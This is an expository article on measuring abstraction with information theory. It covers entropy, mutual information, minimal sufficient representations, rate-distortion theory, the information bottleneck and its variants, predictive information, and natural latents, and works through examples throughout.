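# Abstraction as the Loss of Irrelevant Information in Learning Systems

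## What does it mean to measure an abstraction in bits?

An abstraction is a representation that keeps some of the distinctions among the things it represents and drops the rest. People and learning systems both make abstractions constantly. A program that recognises cats, for example, has to treat millions of different photographs as alike. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, quantifies how much detail a representation retains, how much of that detail bears on a given question, and how much worse the answers get without the discarded detail. Researchers in machine learning, statistics and neuroscience use these quantities to define good abstractions. Some also use them to test the bolder idea that learning systems cope with new situations because they discard what does not matter.

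Explanations of abstraction usually start with maps. John Wentworth's essay *What is Abstraction?* points out that a street map of New York leaves out potholes, facades and water mains, yet still shows distances and which places connect. Cartographers also draw streets far wider than scale would allow, smooth out small bends, and keep a post office or a bridge while leaving out other objects of the same size, as *Visual Abstraction* (2019) describes. Their choices depend on the map's scale and its readers. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, imagines a hiker who can get back to a tent with a map of six places and no record of the clouds or the breeze. That map would be useless for other errands. Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, makes the general point that an abstraction is good or bad only relative to the questions someone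 wants to answer with it.

An abstraction can be defined as a map from a detailed situation X to a simplified version Z that sends at least two values of X to the same Z. X can therefore change without changing Z, but Z cannot change unless X does. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) takes this asymmetry as its starting point. The map may also be random, so that inputs are only partly merged. The general form is an encoder p(z|x), which gives the probability of each representation z for each input x. This definition does not cover everything people call abstraction. Millidge notes that a frictionless plane is a model with one feature of the real plane removed, rather than a coarser picture of it. Such a model works when friction hardly affects the answer.

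### Counting uncertainty

Suppose an object is a square or a circle, red or blue, and on the left or the right. A separate fair coin flip decides each feature, so X consists of three independent bits for shape, colour and position. Someone wants to predict a label Y, which gives the shape but is wrong one time in ten.

The entropy of X measures how uncertain an observer is before looking:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)).

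With eight equally likely objects, this comes to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Uneven odds lower the figure. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, illustrate this with a guessing game over four possibilities with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A player who asks about the most likely remaining option each time needs 1.75 yes-or-no questions on average, and the entropy is also 1.75 bits. In general, the best strategy needs between H(X) and H(X) + 1 questions on average. Entropy never exceeds the logarithm of the number of possibilities, so the hiker's six-place map can hold at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits of information about where the hiker is.

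The measure does not reflect importance. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) deliberately set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem of transmitting messages. Shape, colour and position therefore count for one bit each, and H(X) does not distinguish the one that matters. Relevance has to be defined separately, and here Y defines it.

Conditional entropy, H(X|Z), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after someone has seen Z. An observer who learns only the shape still has 2 bits of uncertainty. In Shannon's example, a noisy line carries 1,000 fair binary digits a second and corrupts one in a hundred. The conditional entropy of the digit sent given the digit received is 0.081 bits, so the line transmits 919 bits of information a second. Subtracting only the ten errors would give 990, which is too high because the recipient does not know *which*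 digits are wrong. If the line corrupted half the digits, the same subtraction would give 500 bits a second, even though the recipient could do as well by tossing a coin.

What Shannon computed there is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z).

Mutual information is the same in either direction. In the world of shapes, the label Y has an entropy of 1 bit. The label is right nine times in ten, so someone who knows the object is still uncertain about the label by H(Y|X) = 0.469 bits. The label therefore carries I(X;Y) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the object.

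One more quantity compares two sets of probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ (p(y)/q(y)),

and it measures the average penalty, in bits, for expecting q when the truth is p. Before seeing the object, an observer gives the two labels even odds. After seeing a square the odds are 0.9 to 0.1. The divergence of the new odds from the old is 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2 = 0.531 bits. The match with the figure above is no accident, because mutual information is the average divergence between the prediction someone makes after looking and the prediction they would have made without looking. Divergence is not a distance, however. With p and q swapped, the same example gives 0.737 bits.

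Programmers say an abstraction "leaks" when the detail it hides still affects the result. Millidge uses the divergence to measure how much an abstraction leaks. He compares the answers the real system gives with the answers one would expect knowing only the abstraction and assuming as little as possible about everything else. If the leak is zero, the abstraction can replace the original system for those questions.

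### Why processing cannot add information

Suppose an encoder computes Z from X and has no other access to Y. The data processing inequality then guarantees that

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

The proof takes a few lines. Consider what X and Z together tell about Y. Counting X first, the total is I(X;Y), since Z came from X and adds nothing to it. Counting Z first, the total is I(Z;Y) plus whatever X can still add once Z is known, written I(X;Y|Z). The two totals must agree, so

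I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y|Z),

and the right-hand side is never negative. It is also the exact price of the abstraction: the average divergence between the prediction from the full input and the prediction from the representation. An encoder that keeps only the colour turns every forecast of 0.9 to 0.1 back into even odds and loses all 0.531 bits.

The inequality also holds for random encoders. If Z is the shape bit, but the encoder randomly flips it one time in ten, Z agrees with the label 82 per cent of the time and I(Z;Y) falls to 0.320 bits. A trained neural network also meets the condition about access. Its weights depend on the past labels used in training, but once they are fixed, the network computes its representation of a new input from that input alone, so the inequality applies.

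A representation may predict badly because its input lacked relevant information. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) separates this missing information, which no later processing can supply, from the relevant information that a transformation has lost. For someone who knows only the colour, the full bit of uncertainty about Y consists of 0.469 bits that were missing from the input and 0.531 bits that the encoder discarded, which a better encoder could keep.

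The inequality means that coarse-graining cannot raise the total predictive information, but it does not guarantee that a coarser description will be simpler. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (2026) makes this point about dependence that shows up only when several inputs are considered together. The share of predictive information that depends on inputs in combination is a ratio, and coarse-graining changes both the numerator and the denominator, so the remaining dependence can look more complex than before. Whether it does depends on the map and the system.

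### Sufficient and minimal

Statisticians worked on a version of this problem long before neural networks. *Sufficiency* (Kempthorne, 2016) describes two ways a procedure for making decisions from data can go wrong, with a definition to guard against each. The procedure may ignore relevant information, which makes it inefficient, or use irrelevant information, which makes it needlessly complex.

A representation Z of an input X is sufficient for Y if it loses no information about Y, so that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). Equivalently, anyone who knows Z can learn nothing more about Y from X. Sufficiency alone doesn't require any compression, since a plain copy of X is sufficient. A sufficient representation is minimal if I(X;Z), the number of bits it retains about the input, is as small as sufficiency allows. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning,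 equivalently describes the minimal sufficient representation as the coarsest grouping of inputs that loses nothing about Y, and notes that it can be computed from any other sufficient representation. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) adds that any irreversible processing of the minimal sufficient representation loses some information about Y.

In a finite world, we can build the abstraction by putting two inputs in the same group exactly when they give the same probabilities for Y. The four squares share one set of probabilities and the four circles share another, so the eight inputs collapse into two groups and only the shape bit remains.

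| What Z keeps | Bits about the input, I(X;Z) | Bits about the label, I(Z;Y) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3 | 0.531 | Sufficient, not minimal |
| Shape and colour | 2 | 0.531 | Sufficient, not minimal |
| Shape | 1 | 0.531 | Sufficient and minimal |
| Shape, flipped one time in ten | 0.531 | 0.320 | Not sufficient |
| Colour and position | 2 | 0 | Not sufficient |

Z must retain a full bit about the input to be sufficient here, which means preserving all 0.531 bits of information about the label. The noisy encoder in the fourth row retains only 0.531 bits about the input, and it preserves only 0.320 bits about the label. Any encoder that retains less than a full bit loses some information about the label, and the information bottleneck is a way to weigh that loss against the reduction in bits retained.

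The minimal representation is unique only up to relabelling. Swapping the codes, so that circles are 0 and squares are 1, changes none of the numbers. The representation is also minimal and sufficient only for this label. If the target were colour, the shape bit would be useless.

### Two senses of "irrelevant"

In ordinary speech, "irrelevant" can mean two things. A feature N may be *independent of the target*, so that N alone gives no information about Y (I(N;Y) = 0). Or it may be *redundant given what has been kept*, so that N gives no further information about Y once Z is known (I(N;Y|Z) = 0). Colour is irrelevant in both senses if Z is the shape bit, which is why the example looks easy.

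Whether a feature can be discarded depends on what the encoder has already kept, not just on whether the feature is independent of the target Y. Suppose each object also carries a printed tag that correctly names its shape. The tag provides 0.531 bits about Y, but it is redundant once the shape has been kept, so it can be discarded. Now suppose an encoder has kept only whether the object belongs to the group "red square or blue circle". Neither that fact nor colour provides any information about Y on its own, but together they determine the shape, so colour now adds 0.531 bits even though it is still independent of Y. Lecture notes by Xie give a smaller example in which two separate coin tosses share no information, but share half a bit once the total number of heads is known.

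N can therefore be discarded safely if it is redundant given Z, because leaving it out loses no relevant information. Independence doesn't guarantee this, since a feature's usefulness depends on which other features are available.

Independence from the target still has its uses. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, call a variable a nuisance if it affects the input and is independent of the target, as lighting affects a photograph without changing what it shows. They prove that for any sufficient representation

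I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y).

A representation can carry no more nuisance information than the bits it retains beyond those that predict the target. For a full copy of X, this limit is 2.469 bits, of which colour and position use 2. For the shape bit, the limit is 0.469 bits, although it carries no information about colour or position. In both cases, the unused 0.469 bits come from noise in the label. When the input fully determines the target, this gap disappears, and a sufficient representation is then as insensitive to nuisances as possible if and only if it is minimal.

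This gives experimenters something to test. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) argues that sufficiency alone is too weak a criterion for identifying brain circuits that represent probabilities, because a raw copy of the sensory input would meet it. The paper adds minimality as a stringent check that a circuit has filtered out nuisance variation, without requiring experimenters to list and test each nuisance.

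### When the abstraction serves a decision

So far the target has been a label that somebody wants to predict. An agent that acts has no such label, and researchers usually describe its situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some *state* and chooses an *action*. It then receives a *reward*, a number that it tries to accumulate, and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the reward and the probability of each next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A *discount factor* between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. At 0.99, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.90 of the same reward now. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each state, possibly at random, and the *value* of a state under a policy is the discounted total reward that the agent can expect from that state onward. Abel illustrates these terms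 with a grid of eleven open cells, four directions of movement, a reward of +1 for reaching one corner and −1 for entering the cell beneath it. A state abstraction groups states so that the agent can treat each group as one. The grouping must now preserve information about rewards and what comes next, rather than a forecast of Y. The strictest common standard, bisimulation, merges states only if they agree on both rewards and what comes next.

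## How much detail can be dropped, and who decides what counts as loss?

A minimal sufficient representation drops only the detail that can be lost without reducing accuracy. Many useful abstractions drop more, just as compressing a photograph can sacrifice some accuracy for a smaller file. Shannon's rate-distortion theory gives the smallest number of bits needed for a chosen level of accuracy. To apply it, someone must first decide how bad each kind of error is, and that decision determines what the abstraction keeps.

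### Rate against distortion

The theory starts from a distortion function d(x,z), the cost of using the representation z in place of the input x. The rate-distortion function is then

R(D) = the minimum of I(X;Z) over all encoders p(z|x) whose average distortion is at most D.

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) gives a counting argument for measuring the rate by mutual information. There are about 2^H(X) inputs, and each group that shares a code has about 2^H(X|Z) members, so the code has to distinguish about 2^I(X;Z) groups. In the earlier example of eight objects, keeping only the shape gives groups of four, so there are 8/4 = 2¹ groups. When the encoder is random, the rate applies to encoding a long run of inputs together. Shannon's theorem guarantees codes arbitrarily close to R(D) bits per input and rules out shorter ones.

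Suppose that naming the wrong shape counts as a loss of 1 and no other mistake counts as a loss. Then R(D) = 1 − h(D) for error rates D up to one half, where h(D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. Perfect accuracy requires 1 bit. Allowing one error in ten lowers the rate to 0.531 bits, so raising accuracy from 90% to 100% takes almost half a bit.

To find the best encoder, put a price β on distortion and minimise I(X;Z) + β × (average distortion). Setting the derivative to zero gives

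p(z|x) = p(z) 2^(−β d(x,z)) / N(x),

where N(x) makes the probabilities for each input add up to 1. The encoder uses a code for x more often if the code is common overall and if it represents x cheaply. The price also equals the steepness of the curve. At one error in ten, β is log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17, which means that a small further cut in the error rate costs 3.17 times as many bits.

The formula is circular, because p(z) on the right-hand side depends on the encoder on the left. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm gets round this by alternating between the two:

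1. Guess how often each code occurs, p(z).
2. Compute the encoder p(z|x) from the formula.
3. Average that encoder over the inputs to get a new p(z).
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the first guess is that the code "square" occurs 80 per cent of the time. With β = log₂ 9, the encoder gives that code to squares with probability 0.973 and to circles with probability 0.308, which lowers its frequency to 64 per cent. The frequency falls to 55 and 52 per cent in the next two rounds and settles at 50 per cent, where the encoder gives the wrong code exactly one time in ten. The iterations always converge to the lowest possible sum of the rate and β times the distortion, and repeating them for other values of β traces the whole of R(D).

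All of this takes d as given, and the mathematics works equally well with other choices of d. If a wrong colour adds 1 to d and a wrong shape adds nothing, the calculation produces the same curve, but the encoder keeps colour and discards shape. If every wrong feature adds 1, the encoder keeps a noisy copy of all three.

Tishby and colleagues set out to fill this gap. Their main example is speech. A transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave, so a listener who cares only about the words could manage with a tiny fraction of the signal. But writing down a distortion function for sound waves would require knowing which components of the signal people perceive, which depends on the auditory system and on the sounds people heard early in life. They argue that choosing an arbitrary distortion function amounts to selecting features arbitrarily.

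### Relevance from a second variable

Their alternative is to name a second variable, Y, and to count as relevant whatever the input reveals about it. For speech, Y could be the transcript. The information bottleneck is the problem of choosing an encoder that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

The first term penalizes every bit kept about the input, and the second rewards every bit kept about the target, so raising β preserves more detail. The method assumes that the joint probabilities of X and Y are known.

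No distortion function appears in this objective, yet one comes out of it. As the previous section showed, the relevant information an encoder loses, I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y), is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between what x predicts about Y and what z predicts. Since I(X;Y) is fixed, minimising the bottleneck objective is the same as minimising

I(X;Z) + β × (average of D(p(y|x)‖p(y|z))).

That is a rate-distortion problem with this divergence as the distortion measure. The divergence follows from measuring both retained detail and relevance by mutual information, so nobody has to choose it separately.

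There is one complication. In ordinary rate-distortion theory d stays put while the encoder changes, but here the forecast p(y|z) shifts whenever inputs move between groups. The way round this is to treat the forecast as a third thing to optimise. For any fixed encoder, the forecast with the smallest average divergence is the weighted average of the forecasts for the inputs in the group, which is the true p(y|z) anyway. Freeing it therefore does not change the answer, and three conditions have to hold together at the optimum:

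p(z|x) = p(z) 2^(−β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|z))) / N(x)

p(z) = Σₓ p(x) p(z|x)

p(y|z) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(z|x) p(x) / p(z)

The first equation assigns inputs to codes that make similar predictions, the second computes how common each code is, and the third updates what each code predicts. Cycling through them is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm with one added step. Each step lowers the same quantity or leaves it unchanged, and that quantity cannot fall below zero, so the procedure converges. Unlike the original algorithm, it may converge to a solution that is only locally best.

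The bottleneck can also be understood as a communication problem. Asoodeh and Calmon (2020), in *Bottleneck Problems*, describe a sender, Alice, who sees only X and sends a limited description to Bob, who then assigns a probability to each possible Y. Bob's loss is log₂(1/q), where q is the probability he gave the actual outcome. The bottleneck solution is the lowest rate at which Alice can keep his average loss below a given level. Information theorists studied the same optimisation in the 1970s to prove limits on communication, long before anyone used it to describe learning.

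### What the shape bit costs

The number of bits an encoder keeps about the input limits how much information it can retain about the target. The bottleneck curve plots the maximum I(Z;Y) for each value of I(X;Z). The curve rises less and less steeply until it reaches I(X;Y), and its slope at any point is 1/β.

The curve has an exact formula for the eight objects. Colour and position have no bearing on the label, so the best encoder uses only shape. If it flips the shape with probability a, it retains 1 − h(a) bits about the input. The code then disagrees with the label with probability 0.1 + 0.8a, so it carries 1 − h(0.1 + 0.8a) bits about the label. Mrs. Gerber's Lemma, which Asoodeh and Calmon restate, proves that no other encoder carries more bits about the label at the same rate.

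| Chance of flipping the shape | β | Bits about the input, I(X;Z) | Bits about the label, I(Z;Y) | Label bits per input bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 or less | 0 | 0 | – |
| 0.3 | 1.60 | 0.119 | 0.075 | 0.633 |
| 0.2 | 1.66 | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.623 |
| 0.1 | 1.81 | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.602 |
| 0.05 | 2.03 | 0.714 | 0.416 | 0.583 |
| 0 | Without limit | 1 | 0.531 | 0.531 |

The row for one flip in ten shows how the three equations fit together. Given a square, the two labels have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Given the code "square", the probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18, a divergence of 0.036 bits. Given the code "circle", they are reversed, and the divergence is 1.786 bits. At β = 1.81, the difference between these divergences makes the wrong code one-ninth as likely as the right one, so one code in ten is flipped. That flip rate gives the 0.82 probability for the code "square".

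Keeping the exact shape nearly doubles the information about the input, from 0.531 bits to 1, but adds only 0.211 bits about the label. The first bits kept about the input therefore add more label information than later ones. The amount of label information also depends on how the encoder discards detail. An encoder could retain 0.531 bits about the input by reporting the exact shape 53.1 per cent of the time and leaving a blank otherwise, but it would have only 0.282 bits about the label, compared with 0.320 for the encoder that always answers and is sometimes wrong.

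Since Z comes from X alone, I(Z;Y) can exceed neither I(X;Z) nor I(X;Y). On the plot, these limits are a diagonal line and a ceiling, which meet where both quantities equal 0.531 bits. The diagonal is only an outer bound, and no encoder reaches the corner by retaining the 0.531 relevant bits and nothing else. An encoder that retains 0.531 bits about X can retain at most 0.320 bits about Y.

The obstacle is the error in the label. An encoder on the diagonal would reveal nothing about X beyond what Y reveals. A label that is wrong one time in ten never settles the shape, so anything Z reveals about the shape is partly information that the label does not provide. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) measures the gap at the top of the curve as the uncertainty about the best forecast that remains once Y is known, which is 0.469 bits here. The gap disappears if different groups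 of inputs never share a label, because the label then reveals the group.

### New distinctions appear at thresholds

The first row of the table does not show the abrupt change at β ≈ 1.56, below which the best encoder discards the input completely. It must do so when β is at most 1, because each bit about the target requires at least one bit about the input, and the reward for a target bit is no larger than the penalty for an input bit. Noise in the target raises the threshold. *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (Wu, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) shows that the threshold is the reciprocal of the curve's slope at the origin. In the example, that slope is (1 − 2 × 0.1)² = 0.64, so the threshold is 1/0.64 = 1.5625.

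They checked the effect on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They kept only the zeros and ones, gave a fifth of the images the wrong label, and trained networks on an approximate version of the objective. Below β = 3.25 the networks did no better than guessing, and just above it their accuracy rose sharply. If every image determined its true digit and the digits were equally common, the formula for the shape bit would put the threshold at 2.78, so the networks began to learn at a somewhat higher β than that. With very noisy labels, the threshold could reach about 500, and someone who tried a few ordinary values of β would conclude that there was nothing to learn.

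The paper also identifies which inputs the encoder separates first. A group of inputs leads to a low threshold if it is large, its labels can be predicted confidently, and those labels are rare elsewhere. For the group of all squares, the paper's formula gives 1.5625 again.

More thresholds appear when the target has more than one part. Suppose Y also includes a report of the colour that is wrong three times in ten. The two features are independent, so the problem splits in two, and colour has its own threshold at 1/(1 − 0.6)² = 6.25. When β is between 1.56 and 6.25, the best encoder keeps some information about shape and none about colour, even though colour is relevant throughout. Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, found the same pattern in image data. Each transition corresponded to the onset of learning a new class,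 and their theory predicted which classes would be learned first in MNIST. In the table, the information grows smoothly from zero once β passes the threshold, so "abrupt" describes only the jump in its rate of growth, from zero to a steep rate.

### Charging for storage

The noisy encoder has an odd feature. It retains 0.531 bits about the shape, but its output is still a square or a circle with equal probability, so storing a single output takes a full bit. Part of what gets stored is the encoder's own noise. Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, argue that in many applications the resource in short supply is storage, such as the number of clusters in a data analysis. They therefore charge for the entropy of the representation and minimise

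H(Z) − β I(Z;Y).

The two objectives differ by H(Z|X), the randomness that the encoder adds. The original objective subtracts this randomness from the cost, and so it favours noisy encoders. Strouse and Schwab reduce that subsidy gradually to zero. In the limit each input goes to a single code, the one with the largest value of

log₂ p(z) − β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|z)).

The first term favors codes that already hold many inputs, so codes with few inputs tend to empty out, and an empty code is never used again. The second term keeps inputs with different predictions apart. For the eight objects, the deterministic version never keeps a partly reliable shape bit. It discards everything until β reaches 1/0.531 = 1.88 and then keeps the shape exactly.

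Strouse and Schwab compared the original and deterministic methods on randomly generated problems with 256 inputs and 32 target values. By the original measure, the two performed about equally well. By the storage measure, the original method did much worse, and at low β it sometimes produced codes with more entropy than the data they were supposed to compress. It had removed information by assigning inputs at random to many codes, when assigning them all to one code would have worked as well. Starting the algorithm closer to a single group narrowed the gap but did not close it. The deterministic algorithm also ran two to five times faster. These problems were synthetic, and Strouse and Schwab called for tests on real data.

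### When the input settles the target

In the noisy example, each β above the threshold gives a different point on the curve. Many classification tasks have no such noise, because each picture has one correct label. Even where people might disagree about a picture, it usually appears only once in the training data, with a single label. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, show that the method behaves quite differently in such cases.

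Suppose the shape label is never wrong. Every bit about the shape is then a bit about the label, so the curve follows the outer bound, rising along the diagonal to 1 bit and then staying flat. The slope is 1 all along the diagonal, so every encoder there ties at β = 1. For any finite β above 1, the best encoder is the one at the corner, which copies the label exactly. Raising β from 1.1 to 100 therefore changes nothing. *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019) states as a theorem that, in this case, many values of β give the same compression and the same performance.

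Almost any β will find the corner, which suits a user who wants only that solution. A user who wants a graded series of coarser abstractions cannot get one by varying β. A small amount of noise hardly helps, because the solutions then cluster near the corner. The problem also occurs with some imperfect labels. If the label is always right when present but missing one time in ten, Asoodeh and Calmon's results give a straight line of slope 0.9, and all points on it tie at β = 1.11.

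Kolchinsky and colleagues restore β's control over compression by squaring the first term and minimising I(X;Z)² − β I(Z;Y). The penalty for each extra bit now grows with the rate, so each β has one best rate. For the noise-free shape bit, that rate is β/2, up to a maximum of one bit, so β = 1 gives half a bit. They tested both objectives on MNIST with a network that passed each image through two noisy units. The original objective gave only three outcomes: no compression, ten tight clusters (one per digit), and total collapse. With the squared version, lowering β merged the digits into six clusters, then three, then one.

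The repair recovers the curve but does not make the points on it informative. One optimal encoder, exactly on the diagonal, outputs the correct label with some probability and a fixed symbol otherwise, so it groups nothing by similarity. The clusters in the experiment were hardly better. One run put 1 and 7 in clusters of their own and lumped the other eight digits together, and other runs at the same setting merged different digits. The deterministic bottleneck excludes the random mixture but has the same problem with β. If the classes are equally common, its objective also does not favor grouping border collies with golden retrievers over grouping them with teapots. This is a serious limit on using the bottleneck to find natural categories from labels alone.

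### From bits to decisions

Mutual information with Y also has a narrower meaning than "usefulness". It measures the gain for someone who reports probabilities and pays the logarithmic penalty that Bob paid. People often use a representation for something else, such as choosing one action. Asoodeh and Calmon had already replaced mutual information with measures that exactly track the chance of a correct guess or the squared error of an estimate. Kamatsuka and Yoshida (2026), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method*, build the decision into the problem. They keep I(X;Z) as the cost of detail and replace I(Z;Y) with the expected value of sample information, an idea from statistical decision theory:

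(smallest expected loss without seeing Z) − (smallest expected loss after seeing Z).

With the logarithmic penalty, this difference equals I(Z;Y), which gives the original bottleneck. With squared error, it is the reduction in variance. With a loss of 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, it is the gain in accuracy. In the original example, an uninformed guess about the label is right half the time. Knowing the exact shape raises this to 90 per cent, and knowing the noisy shape bit raises it to 82 per cent. The first 0.531 bits therefore raise accuracy by 32 percentage points, and the remaining 0.469 bits raise it by only 8.

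The change can also make relevant information worthless. Suppose an object's shape predicts its label correctly 95 per cent of the time for red objects and 85 per cent for blue ones. Colour then adds about 0.021 bits of information about the label beyond what shape provides, because it shows how reliable the prediction is. But the best guess is the one shape gives, whatever the colour, so colour can be dropped without making guesses less accurate. Someone placing a bet might still want to keep it.

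The algorithm keeps its three steps, but in the encoder equation the average loss from acting on z when the input was x replaces the divergence. For the logarithmic penalty, that loss equals the divergence plus an amount that is the same for every code, so the equation reduces to the original. Kamatsuka and Yoshida tried two measures of value on a small problem with three inputs and two codes. At the same rate, about 0.36 bits, the encoder based on mutual information assigned the third input to the first code 78 per cent of the time, while the one based on squared error did so 94 per cent of the time. The choice of measure therefore changed the abstraction even though the data and the rate were the same. Like the original method, the algorithm may stop at a local optimum.

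### Who picks the target?

The obvious objection to the bottleneck is that someone still has to decide what matters by choosing Y. A good representation of speech discards the speaker's voice if Y is the transcript, and most of the words if Y is the speaker's identity. The equations give no reason to prefer either target. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* describes a heated debate over what "relevant information" means, and traces the idea back to Fisher's 1922 work on statistics. Kolchinsky and colleagues support the objection on technical grounds, pointing out that telling a sensible grouping of classes from a silly one requires a measure of similarity or distortion between the classes, which the bottleneck was supposed to make unnecessary. The decision-theoretic version requires the user to supply a loss function as well as a target.

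A target is much easier to specify than a distortion function. A distortion function for speech has to assign a penalty to every combination of sound wave and code, and nobody knows how to choose those penalties. A target requires recordings paired with transcripts, which people produce anyway, and the penalties then follow from the statistics of the pairs. Tishby and colleagues list other fields where such pairs exist, including protein sequences with their three-dimensional structures and recordings of neural activity with the stimuli that triggered it.

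The reply is good but limited. Choosing Y still takes human judgement, but people can name their choice in a word and argue about it, and it replaces thousands of penalties they would otherwise have to invent. Choosing Y helps less when there are too few available pairs to estimate the probabilities, and not at all when nobody yet knows what the representation will be for.

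## Can relevance be defined without naming a task?

A company trains a language model long before customers use it, so no single target Y determines which details are relevant during training. Researchers have proposed keeping information from the past that helps predict the future, information that several parts of the world share, or information that agents with very different goals would all value. None of these approaches needs labels, but each requires some other choice.

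### What the past reveals about the future

Acting takes time, so a sensation can help an animal only if it carries information about the world later, when the animal acts. In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby conclude that an organism has no use for information that predicts nothing. They define predictive information as the mutual information between the past and the future of a stream of observations. In the information bottleneck, X is then the past and Y is the future, so the stream supplies both.

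Most of what an observer takes in turns out not to be predictive. Write S(T) for the entropy of a stretch of length T. The information it shares with the next stretch, of length T′, is

S(T) + S(T′) − S(T + T′).

Any part of the entropy that grows in proportion to length cancels out, leaving only the part that grows more slowly. Bialek and colleagues measured this remainder in simulated chains of a billion spins, each pointing up or down under the influence of others. When neighbouring spins influenced each other with a fixed strength, the remainder stayed constant, because each spin depended only on the one before it. When the strength changed every 400,000 spins, the remainder grew with the logarithm of the length, because a longer stretch gives a better estimate of the current strength. When many strengths changed, including some between distant spins, it grew as a power of the length.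 Predictive information therefore also measures how much there is to learn about a source. If a finite number of parameters describes the source, that number determines how fast the logarithmic growth is.

In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield measure how much an observer must remember to make these predictions. They put two pasts in the same group exactly when both give the same probabilities for every possible future. They call the groups causal states, and the entropy of the current state the statistical complexity of the process. A minimal sufficient representation is constructed the same way, but with a label in place of the whole future.

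In one simple stream of 0s and 1s, a 0 always follows a 1, and a fair coin decides what follows a 0. The last symbol contains all the information the past has about the future, so there are two causal states. In the long run a third of the symbols are 1s, so storing the state takes h(1/3) = 0.918 bits. An observer with no memory would also have 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the next symbol. An observer who knows the state is uncertain only after a 0, which is two-thirds of the time, so the average uncertainty is 0.667 bits. The predictive information is the difference, 0.252 bits. A thousand symbols carry about 667 bits in total, but only 0.252 bits of that is information about later symbols.

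The observer thus stores 0.918 bits to gain 0.252 bits of information about the future. In *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes*, Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield (2009) study the difference, which they call crypticity. It is the uncertainty about the present state that would remain even for someone who saw the entire future. If the next symbol is a 1, the last one must have been a 0. If the next symbol is a 0, which happens two-thirds of the time, the last one is equally likely to have been a 0 or a 1, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is therefore 0.667 bits.

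Other simple processes behave differently, as Mahoney and colleagues and *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) show.

| Process | Statistical complexity (bits) | Predictive information (bits) | Crypticity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coin tosses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 in strict alternation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A 0 always follows a 1 | 0.918 | 0.252 | 0.667 |
| 1s come only in blocks of even length | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0 |

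Coin tosses are as random as a binary stream can be, yet they require no memory. The process in the last row also has only two causal states, but no fixed window of recent symbols is always enough to identify the current one. The observer has to know whether the number of 1s in the current run is odd or even, however long the run has lasted, but can forget the exact number.

Predictive information sets an upper limit on how much information can be useful, but some of it may be useless. A ticking clock is perfectly predictable, so an observer who keeps all predictive information will track the ticking whether or not it matters.

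### What separate parts have in common

A film of a barking dog has a picture and a soundtrack. Without being given a task, a compressor could keep only the information in each that helps predict the other. This would preserve the fact that a dog is barking and discard the grain of the picture and the hiss of the microphone, so the film could not be rebuilt from the result.

Suppose one camera records the shape and colour of the eight objects from earlier, and another records their shape and position. The two views share only the shape bit, which is what the label picked out before, but here no label is needed. If both cameras recorded colour, however, the views would share both shape and colour. The choice of views therefore partly determines what counts as relevant, as the choice of target did before.

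Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this into a theory of when two minds must share a concept. A latent is a variable in someone's model that explains the observations without being one of them. They call a latent Z natural over two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: the parts are independent given Z, so I(X₁;X₂|Z) = 0.
- Redundancy: each part alone determines Z, so H(Z|X₁) = H(Z|X₂) = 0.

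Their standard example is a gas at equilibrium. The temperature is redundant because any sizeable chunk gives nearly the same value, and it mediates because, given the temperature, the details of one chunk reveal almost nothing about a distant one. Either condition alone would be too weak. A full copy of X₁ satisfies mediation and a constant satisfies redundancy, but neither is much of an abstraction.

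Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, each of which mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

For the "if" direction, redundancy means Alice can compute her latent from either X₁ or X₂ and get the same answer. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two answers are too. Since the answers are also always equal, they cannot vary once Bob's latent is fixed, which means Bob's latent determines Alice's. For the converse, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, since it trivially mediates. Alice's guarantee then requires X₁ to determine her latent, and the same argument applies to X₂, which gives redundancy. If both latents are natural, each determines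 the other, so they differ only in their labels.

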